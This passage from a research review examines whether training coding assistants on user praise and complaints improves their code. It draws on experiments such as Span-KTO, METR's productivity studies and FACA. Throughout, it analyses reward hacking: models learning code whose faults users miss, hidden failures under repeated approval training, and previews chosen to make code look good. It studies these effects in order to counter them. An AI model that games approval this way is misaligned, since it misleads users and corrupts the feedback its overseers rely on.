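Liu and colleagues then tested whether complaints identify the answers from which a model can learn most. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to requests from the conversations, then fine-tuned two older 7-billion-parameter models on these answers. They also used KTO for comparison. The table shows the results with WildChat data. MT-Bench has 80 short questions, and WildBench has longer and harder ones.

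| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| KTO on praise and complaints | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers after complaints, complaint hidden | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers after complaints, complaint shown | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

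On MT-Bench, both models did best when trained on answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote after seeing the user's complaint. On WildBench, they did much better when trained on new answers to random requests. So complaints didn't reliably identify more useful training material, and using their content lowered scores on harder tasks. The researchers suggest that WildBench requests are already clear, and that a model trained to guess unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

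With KTO, Vicuna improved slightly on one benchmark and got worse on the other. Mistral improved on both, but it started with a score of −19, which left plenty of room to improve. GPT-4 scored all the answers, so these results are only indirect evidence about correctness. Span-KTO, which used engineers' feedback about code and was evaluated with tests, did better. Perhaps engineers give more accurate feedback than chatbot users, but the models, labels and training methods also differed.

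### Can developers tell how much an assistant helps?

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) found that even experts badly misjudged an assistant's effect on their own work. Sixteen developers completed 246 real tasks in large projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI tools for each task. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

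The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks with AI actually took 19% longer (with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%). The developers had recorded their own working times, but still thought AI had sped them up.

METR (2026) ran a follow-up from August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had taken part in the first study now took 18% less time with AI (interval 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new developers took 4% less (interval 15% less to 9% more). METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without it. The hourly pay had also dropped from $150 to $50. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more by early 2026, but can't say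 by how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an independent re-analysis, found gains of 5% to 25%, depending on its assumptions and which tasks and developers it counted.

In a survey METR (2026) published in May, participants reported a median threefold increase in their speed. METR gives tentative reasons for doubting that the increase was this large. Its own staff reported the smallest increase in the value of their work of any group it studied, perhaps because they knew how wrong such impressions had been before.

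A developer who misjudges how long a task took may still notice a bug in the code. Overrating AI in general wouldn't necessarily harm training, because if users overrated every answer equally, the better answers would still get the better reactions. The harm arises when users overrate some kinds of answer more than others, which METR's experiments didn't test.

*The RealHumanEval* (2024) compared how much time different models saved programmers with how often the programmers accepted their suggestions. CodeLlama-34b and GPT-3.5 both saved time compared with the smaller CodeLlama-7b, but programmers accepted only 5% of CodeLlama-34b's suggestions, compared with 15% of GPT-3.5's and 9% of CodeLlama-7b's. The difference between the two CodeLlama models could be due to chance, but acceptance wasn't a reliable guide to time saved. The programmers' comments suggested that CodeLlama-34b seemed to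 lack context, and its chat answers were slightly slower. A small delay can annoy people whatever the quality of the code, so a reward based on their reactions could also reflect that annoyance.

### Mistakes by the labelling model

Even an accurate complaint is useful only if the LLM judge detects it. For *SWE-chat*, two people agreed in 94.4% of cases on whether a message was pushback. The model that labelled the full dataset matched the experts on 79 of 100 messages. A larger model matched them on 83, but would have cost much more because its input for each message included the whole preceding conversation.

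A 21% error rate may matter less for the overall pushback rate than for individual labels. If false alarms and misses were about equally common, they would largely cancel out, and the reported pushback rate of 45.7% would be nearly right. If all the errors were false alarms, the true rate would be about 25%, and if all were misses, about 67%. But training uses individual labels, and a wrong penalty for one answer doesn't cancel out a missing penalty for another.

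Other teams also found their judges unreliable. Tang and colleagues had a model collect 29,896 episodes of disagreement and then check each one against the evidence. Only 53.9% passed. In some rejected cases, the developer hadn't objected, and the model had applied its own standard for how an agent should behave. In others, it had attributed a failure to the agent when the log didn't show the cause. Two experts judged 93% of a sample of the episodes that passed to be genuine, so a second pass can help a great deal. In complete chatbot conversations, the model that Liu and colleagues used found only 35.9% of the messages that contained feedback, and only 61.1% of the messages it flagged contained any.

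The judge's mistakes add to the users' mistakes. In the invented case, a judge that correctly classified 95% of complaints and 95% of other messages would assign 194 negative labels. Of these, 118 would belong to faulty answers, so 61% of negative labels would be right instead of 75%. If the judge's accuracy were 80%, it would assign 296 negative labels and only 38% would be right. Most of the wrong labels would then come from the 840 answers that received no complaint, because there are so many of them.

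### Random error slows learning, systematic error misdirects it

Training can cope with a surprising number of wrong labels if the errors are random, meaning that they are equally likely for all kinds of code. Let q be the share of answers with a fault, n the share of faults that users notice and f the share of sound answers that they wrongly complain about. The complaint rate is then:

```
n × q + f × (1 − q)  =  f + (n − f) × q
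```

As long as n is greater than f, more faults lead to more complaints. In the invented case, where 20% of answers are faulty, the complaint rate is 0.05 + 0.55 × 0.20, or 16%. Suppose the model could also write in a second style, with faults in 30% of answers. The complaint rate for that style would be 21.5% if users noticed the faults equally often. Learning to avoid complaints would therefore move the model towards the first style, which has fewer faults.

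The true difference between the styles is 10 percentage points, but because of the noise, complaint rates differ by only 5.5. A developer would need about 2.7 times as many answers to detect the difference with the same confidence as with perfect labels, which is feasible with a large user base. Random mistakes by the judge shrink the measured difference further and require still more data, but they don't reverse it.

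Now suppose the faults in the second style are harder to see. When the shop owner's export meets an order with a missing date, for example, code in the first style stops with an error, while code in the second leaves the order out and carries on. If users notice only 20% of the faults in the second style, the numbers change:

| | Answers with a fault | Faults noticed | Answers with a complaint | Faulty share of answers without a complaint |
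|---|---|---|---|---|
| First style | 20% | 60% | 16% | 9.5% |
| Second style, equally visible faults | 30% | 60% | 21.5% | 15.3% |
| Second style, hidden faults | 30% | 20% | 9.5% | 26.5% |

The second style now has 50% more faults than the first but draws fewer complaints (9.5% compared with 16%). Training would therefore favour the second style, as it would whenever users notice fewer than about 42% of that style's faults. More data would only make this wrong preference more certain.

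The errors in real feedback are unlikely to be purely random. Users kept more agent-written code in the sessions with the most vulnerabilities, and small bugs go unrecorded in logs more often than violated instructions do. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the trained model also wrote incorrect programs whose errors people found harder to catch. But the size of the bias is unknown, and it may be small for faults that users encounter every day.

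A developer could measure the bias by testing answers that drew no complaint. In a random sample of 500 such answers from each style, the developer should find about 48 faulty ones in the first style and 133 in the second, even though users had complained less about the second. These 1,000 tests would clearly show the difference, which could not be detected from user reactions even if there were millions of them.

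## Whether further training keeps approval tied to correct code

Training a model on users' reactions changes its answers, so reactions that were good evidence about the answers before training can become poor evidence afterwards. We can track this change by comparing how often users approve correct answers with how often they approve wrong ones. As long as the two rates differ, approval contains some information about correctness.

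Suppose 60% of a model's answers are correct, and users approve 90% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones. They then approve 70% of all answers, and 77% of the approved answers are correct. Under Shapira and colleagues' covariance formula, weak training on approval changes the share of correct answers by approximately

```
β × q × (1 − q) × (a − w)
```

where β is the strength of training, q is the share of correct answers, and a and w are the approval rates for correct and wrong ones. Here the change is 0.12β, so the code improves.

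But the same training also favours wrong answers that users approve over wrong answers they reject. If users come to approve 75% of the wrong answers, overall approval rises from 70% to 84%, even though no more answers are correct. Only 64% of the approved answers are then correct, and the next change in the share of correct answers shrinks to 0.036β. If users approved 90% of the wrong answers, approval would be unrelated to correctness, and above 90%, training on approval would make the code worse.

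### Why the experiments seem to disagree

The experiments on training with approval may have caught this process at different points.

| Experiment | Amount of training | Who judged, and when | Independent check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Team, Span-KTO | Up to two passes over old logs | Senior engineers, in their next message | Tests, apparently used to pick the best saved version | More tests passed |
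| Cursor, Composer 1.5 | A new version about every five hours | Developers at work, mostly within an hour | Tests before each release, and monitoring | Fewer complaints, more edits kept |
| Wen and colleagues, programs | Reinforcement learning on two simple tests per problem | Students, within ten minutes, after training | None in the reward | More approval, hardly any more correct programs |
| Williams and colleagues, bookings | Several cycles of ratings and retraining | Simulated users, after each conversation | None in the main experiment | Hidden failures within a few cycles |

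Span-KTO learned from reactions to logged answers, so training had little chance to reinforce whichever of the model's own habits pleased people. In the booking experiment, users rated each new version of the model, so every cycle could reinforce such habits. One offline pass can therefore improve code even if many online cycles with the same kind of users would not.

The experiments differ in several respects at once, so we can't tell which difference matters most. Some other evidence suggests that the amount of training matters. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system, RLUF, which learned from user reactions in a live product and showed reward hacking when training optimized too heavily for those reactions.

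### Adding reactions to a verified result

Zhao and colleagues' method, Feedback-Aware Credit Assignment (FACA), includes an independent check in the reward. They trained customer-service agents to use tools for tasks such as changing a flight booking, while a language model played the customer. At the end of each conversation, a program checked the database and gave a reward R of 1 for success or 0 for failure.

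A final reward applies equally to everything the agent did, including a mistake and its later repair. FACA uses the customer's next message to score each response separately. With each message, the simulated customer produces a label that the agent never sees. Confirming, closing the conversation or supplying information the agent asked for gives the previous response a score f of +1. A vague message gives 0. Asking for clarification, challenging a solution or changing the goal gives −1.

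The agent attempts each task several times, and FACA compares the attempts within that group:

```
result:    A_o = (R − average R) / (standard deviation of R)
reaction:  A_p = (f − average f at this round) / (standard deviation of f)
total:     A   = A_o + λ × A_p        (λ = 0.5)
```

Training makes a response more probable if A is positive and less probable if it is negative. Suppose two of four attempts succeed, so A_o is +1 for the successes and −1 for the failures. At the second round, the customer confirms in one success and one failure and objects in the other two. The totals are then 1.5 for the success the customer confirmed, 0.5 for the other success, −0.5 for the failure the customer confirmed and −1.5 for the other failure. The customer's approval therefore reduces the penalty for a failed attempt but doesn't turn it into a reward.

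The researchers compared FACA with training on the final result alone, using the same starting model, simulated customer and training settings. Over nine sets of tasks, FACA raised the average success rate from 34.7% to 40.6% for a model with 8 billion parameters and from 42.5% to 52.7% for one with 14 billion. These are averages of three training runs, and FACA was ahead in every run.

The gains were uneven. On one set of telecom tasks, the larger model's success rate rose from 26.3% to 83.6%, while on one set of retail tasks it fell from 69.0% to 62.3%. Telecom customers carry out some steps on their own phones and report what happened, so their replies often show directly whether the agent's instructions worked. Retail customers may be unable to see whether the agent changed the right record. If that explains the difference, FACA should help most in coding when users paste errors or describe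 what the program did, and least when they comment on code they haven't tried.

The study also includes the shuffled-label control that the Span-KTO experiments lacked. In a single run with the smaller model, the average was 39.4% with correctly matched reactions, 34.7% without reactions and 32.7% with randomised ones. It was 33.9% when the researchers credited each reaction to a response one round away from the correct one. So the gain came from the information in customers' reactions about particular responses.

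### When every attempt fails

FACA's protection does not cover groups in which every attempt has the same result, because A_o is then zero for all of them and only the reactions affect training. This happened in 39% of groups with the smaller model and 31% with the larger one. In some of these groups every attempt succeeded, and reactions can usefully favour the smoother conversation. But if every attempt failed, FACA rewards the failures that the customer liked best.

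The shop owner's export could easily produce such a group. If none of the attempts gets the time zone right, a good date test fails them all, so it can't rank them. An attempt that received "works, thanks" would then get a positive reward, just as it would without the test.

A rare reaction can also outweigh the verified result. Suppose seven of eight attempts fail, and the customer approves one of the failures but objects to every other attempt in that round. The approved failure has an A_o of about −0.38, but the approval adds 0.5 × 2.65, or about 1.32, so its total is positive. Zhao and colleagues limit λ to 0.5 so that the verified result dominates overall, and they acknowledge that this reduces the risk of reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it.

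During training, the share of positive reactions rose from 70.0% in the first 40 steps to 82.5% in the last 40. Success rates rose too, so at least part of the approval was deserved. But we can't tell from the overall rates whether approval stayed tied to correct code, because they don't show whether approval of failed attempts also rose.

The researchers tested FACA only with simulated customers and did all its training with one fixed simulator. Real users don't supply private labels, so a developer would need an LLM judge to infer them from the messages, and the judge would make some errors. None of the main tasks involved writing software in a real project. The method also needs a verified result for every training task, so it can't help with work that lacks a way to verify the result, though it might help a developer get more from work that has one.

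### Discarding praise for faulty code

A developer can narrow this gap by discarding praise for code that fails a check. Complaints about that code stay in the data, because the failed check gives no reason to doubt them.

Suppose 25 of 100 praised answers are faulty. A check that catches 15 of them and wrongly rejects four sound answers leaves ten faulty answers among 81, so the faulty share falls from 25% to 12%. Those ten have faults that the user did not notice and the check did not detect. Repeated training can make such faults more common, as it did in Williams and colleagues' work even with a filter. A developer therefore needs to update the check regularly and to have a second check that is not used in training.

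In a method like FACA, the point at which the developer removes the praise also matters. Suppose four attempts all fail, and the reactions are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If the developer changes the positive scores to 0 before the comparison, the scores become 0, 0, −1 and −1, with an average of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A_p is therefore still +1, +1, −1 and −1, and failures that avoid a complaint get the same reward as before. To remove that reward, the developer would have to do the comparison first and then set the positive values of A_p to zero for failed attempts.

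Even that wouldn't remove the problem completely. Making the failures that draw complaints less likely can make other failures more likely, just as Composer's broken tool calls became more common when they weren't penalized. There is also little direct evidence for this remedy. The closest support comes from Wen and colleagues, whose model trained on full test suites misled people far less, but that experiment replaced the weak reward instead of filtering users' praise.

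### Asking for a verdict later

Another proposal is to collect the user's judgement after they have seen how the code works in practice. The shop owner's initial "Works, thanks" would then count for less than what they said after the accounts were due.

Waiting longer to collect feedback helps only if it exposes hidden faults more than visible ones. In the earlier example of two coding styles, the worse style drew fewer complaints because its faults were harder to see. Suppose that after a month users have noticed 80% of the faults in the better style, so they complain about 20% of its answers. The worse style draws more complaints only if users have noticed over 55% of its faults. If they have noticed 50%, the feedback still favours the worse style.

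A late complaint also concerns an old version of the model, but a developer can still turn it into a test, because the requirement it revealed usually still applies. Once the accountant has reported the missing evening orders, the developer can write a test for them and use it to score the current model's answers straight away.

A developer could simulate the later use instead of waiting for it, and show the user the result before asking for feedback. This works well for code because it can be run on realistic data. For example, the system could export last January's orders and show the monthly total next to the figure in the accounts. An owner who sees that the two totals differ has much better evidence of whether the code works than one who has glanced at a few midday orders.

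However, the preview must include a case that would reveal the fault. If the assistant chooses the sample data, training on the user's verdict will also reward it for choosing samples that make the code look good. A separate program should therefore choose the data or use the user's real records. A preview also can't show a fault that depends on something nobody has simulated, such as a second shop opening in another time zone.

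### Reverts and bug reports

Later changes to a project provide evidence of whether the code was correct, without anyone asking the user for an opinion. A developer could trace reverts (commits that undo earlier ones), bug reports and urgent fixes back to the session that produced the code, and compare how often they occur for code from each version of the model. Unlike a thank-you message, these events often occur because somebody used the code and it failed.

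Code that nobody reverted isn't necessarily correct, because it may never have been used. If users abandon half of a model's projects within a week, those projects will produce almost no bug reports. Code in popular projects is tested and changed more, so it can look worse than neglected code. A comparison should cover only code that people still run, over the same length of time, and separate bug fixes from changes in what the user wanted. Separating them takes judgement, because commit messages don't always give the reason for a change.

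The evidence here is also limited. The closest example is Cursor's Keep Rate, which the company describes as an evaluation tool, not a training reward. If reverts were used as a reward, a model might learn to reduce them by writing code that is hard to remove or that reports few errors. Using reverts only for evaluation would reduce this risk.

### Three ways to build a simulated user

Testing these remedies on the public would expose people to an assistant that might be learning to mislead them. With simulated users, developers can run many training cycles without that risk and repeat the same experiment with more or less careful users. The value of the results depends on how the simulated users were built.

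Wu and colleagues start with tasks that have tests. The simulated user draws on a fixed pool of facts about the bug and takes on one of eight personas. Each persona describes the symptom either clearly or vaguely, and has no view of the cause, a correct view, or one of two kinds of mistaken view. One kind of mistaken user changes their mind when given a reasoned explanation, while the more stubborn kind wants a test result, a reproduction of the bug or evidence from the code. The persona can change from round to round, at rates the researchers measured in real company sessions.

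Three of four agents scored lower with the changing users than with one who always described the bug clearly and correctly. In only 0.72% of the real sessions, the user stayed that clear for five consecutive rounds on the same issue. People also spent 50 hours in total checking whether simulated messages were plausible and revising the rules that had produced bad ones.

*SWE-WhatIf* simulates a specific user from a recorded session. A model lists what the user wanted, the criteria for meeting each goal, and the circumstances in which the user raised or dropped it. After each response from a new agent, the simulator checks these criteria, updates the list and writes the next message in the user's style. If the original user objected because the agent committed too early, the simulated user objects only if the new agent does the same.

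Across 89 sessions, a model judge rated the similarity between simulated and real replies at 53.2 out of 100. The score fell to 44.9 when the simulator wrote three replies in a row, because it had to build on its own earlier messages. Sixteen developers read simulated replies based on their own sessions and marked 49% as "Sounds like me", 38% as partly like them and 13% as unlike them. Some said the simulated version was too formal or kept insisting on a point they would have dropped.

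In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to act as a user. It first learned to predict people's next messages from about 21 million examples. It then trained on 2,155 conversations in which people also reported why they wrote each message and what they thought of the answers. Finally, reinforcement learning rewarded it for simulating people well, including 13 awkward habits such as tightening the requirements late or refusing to answer a question. The most common of these habits in the annotated conversations was judging an answer by a standard the user hadn't stated.

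Such training matters because ordinary assistants are unrealistically easy to work with when they play the user. On a set of customer-service tasks, a GPT-5.5 agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with real people, but in 82.4% to 84.4% when leading general-purpose models played the user. Across tasks of varying difficulty, success rates with MIMESIS differed from those with real users by about 7 percentage points on average, compared with 19 for GPT-5.5 as the user. A judge could still distinguish MIMESIS's conversations from human ones about 89% of the time.

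Phan and colleagues also used the simulator to train agents, which scored an average of 29.5 with nine other simulated users, compared with 26.1 for agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. The gain carried over to unfamiliar simulators, but the comparison included no real people and no work on a software project.

### What simulated users can't show about being misled

None of the three simulators was built to measure how often people approve bad code, and each would underestimate it in some way. In Wu and colleagues' benchmark, tests run after every response and help determine what the simulated user says next. The session continues until the tests pass or the rounds run out. Because the simulated user learns about every remaining failure, it can't mistakenly declare the job finished. The benchmark can therefore show whether an agent gives in to a wrong diagnosis, but not whether it gets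 approval for bad code.

*SWE-WhatIf* assumes that users accepted any outcome they didn't object to. A simulated shop owner would therefore have no criterion for the time zone, and would accept the wrong dates as the real owner did. But the simulator reads every tool call and its result, whereas a real user may skim them, so the simulator might catch a false claim about a test that the owner would have believed.

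MIMESIS learned to be difficult in realistic ways. Its 13 habits include asserting false facts and abandoning a problem before it is solved, but none involves trusting a false report or being satisfied with broken code. A developer who trained an agent with such a user would learn how the agent copes with demanding people, but not how it treats trusting ones.

A developer could adapt these tools by keeping the tests for scoring but hiding the results from the simulated user, who would see only the assistant's message and the parts of the program a real user might open. The developer could then set the share of faults the user notices, such as 20% or 60%, and train for many cycles to see whether a remedy works at that level. But only studies of real people can show which percentage is realistic and how a convincing message changes it. Developers would therefore have good reason to reject remedies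 that fail in simulation, but would still need to test the others with real people.

### An experiment that could settle the question

A better experiment would train four copies of one model, each on a different reward signal. The first would learn from labels on users' replies, the second from test results, the third from both, with test results weighted more heavily, and the fourth from shuffled user labels. All four would use the same training method and amount of data, and the researchers would repeat each run at least three times.

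Volunteers would bring real tasks and work with a randomly assigned version of the assistant, without knowing which. For each task, after the user has reacted to the code, an engineer would ask what it should do, including details such as the time zone. Asking about time zones earlier might prompt the user to check the dates. The engineer would then write two sets of tests, one available for training and one kept hidden. After each training cycle, the new versions would go back to users, for at least five or six cycles.

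The researchers would measure four things over time:

- approval, using the users' own reactions
- success on the hidden tests
- ratings by experts who see the code but not the assistant's message or the name of the version
- reverts and bug fixes during the next three months, for code that people still use

Several experts should rate each sample, since METR found that even experienced maintainers often disagree.

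The approval rate for wrong answers would be the most informative number. It could rise simply because a better model fixes the obvious faults first, leaving those that are harder to see. The model trained on tests provides a comparison. If the rate rises for both models, harder faults may be the cause. If it rises much more for the model trained on approval, that training is probably making faults harder to notice. To tell a rise from 40% to 50% apart from chance, the researchers would need about 385 wrong answers from each version. If a quarter of answers are wrong, that means roughly 1,540 answers per version, which is a lot of work for volunteers but feasible for a company with many users.

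| Result after several cycles | What it would favour |
|---|---|
| The model trained on users' labels matches or beats the one trained on tests on hidden tests, expert ratings and reverts | Trusting users |
| The model trained on tests does best, and adding users' labels brings no gain | Trusting an independent check |
| The model trained on both does best on all three | Using reactions as a supplement to a check |
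| Approval of the first model keeps rising while its hidden-test and expert scores stall or fall, and users approve more of its wrong answers | Distrusting approval as a target |
| The model trained on shuffled labels does as well as the one trained on real labels | None of the views, because the gains don't come from users' judgements |

The results could also be mixed. The model trained on tests might score higher on hidden tests but lower on expert ratings, perhaps because its code works but is hard to maintain. That would count against relying on tests alone. The model trained on users' labels might keep up for two cycles but fall behind by the sixth. In that case, Span-KTO's gains would be real and the warnings about approval would also be correct, and a developer would need to know how many cycles of training on approval they can safely run before an independent check is needed.
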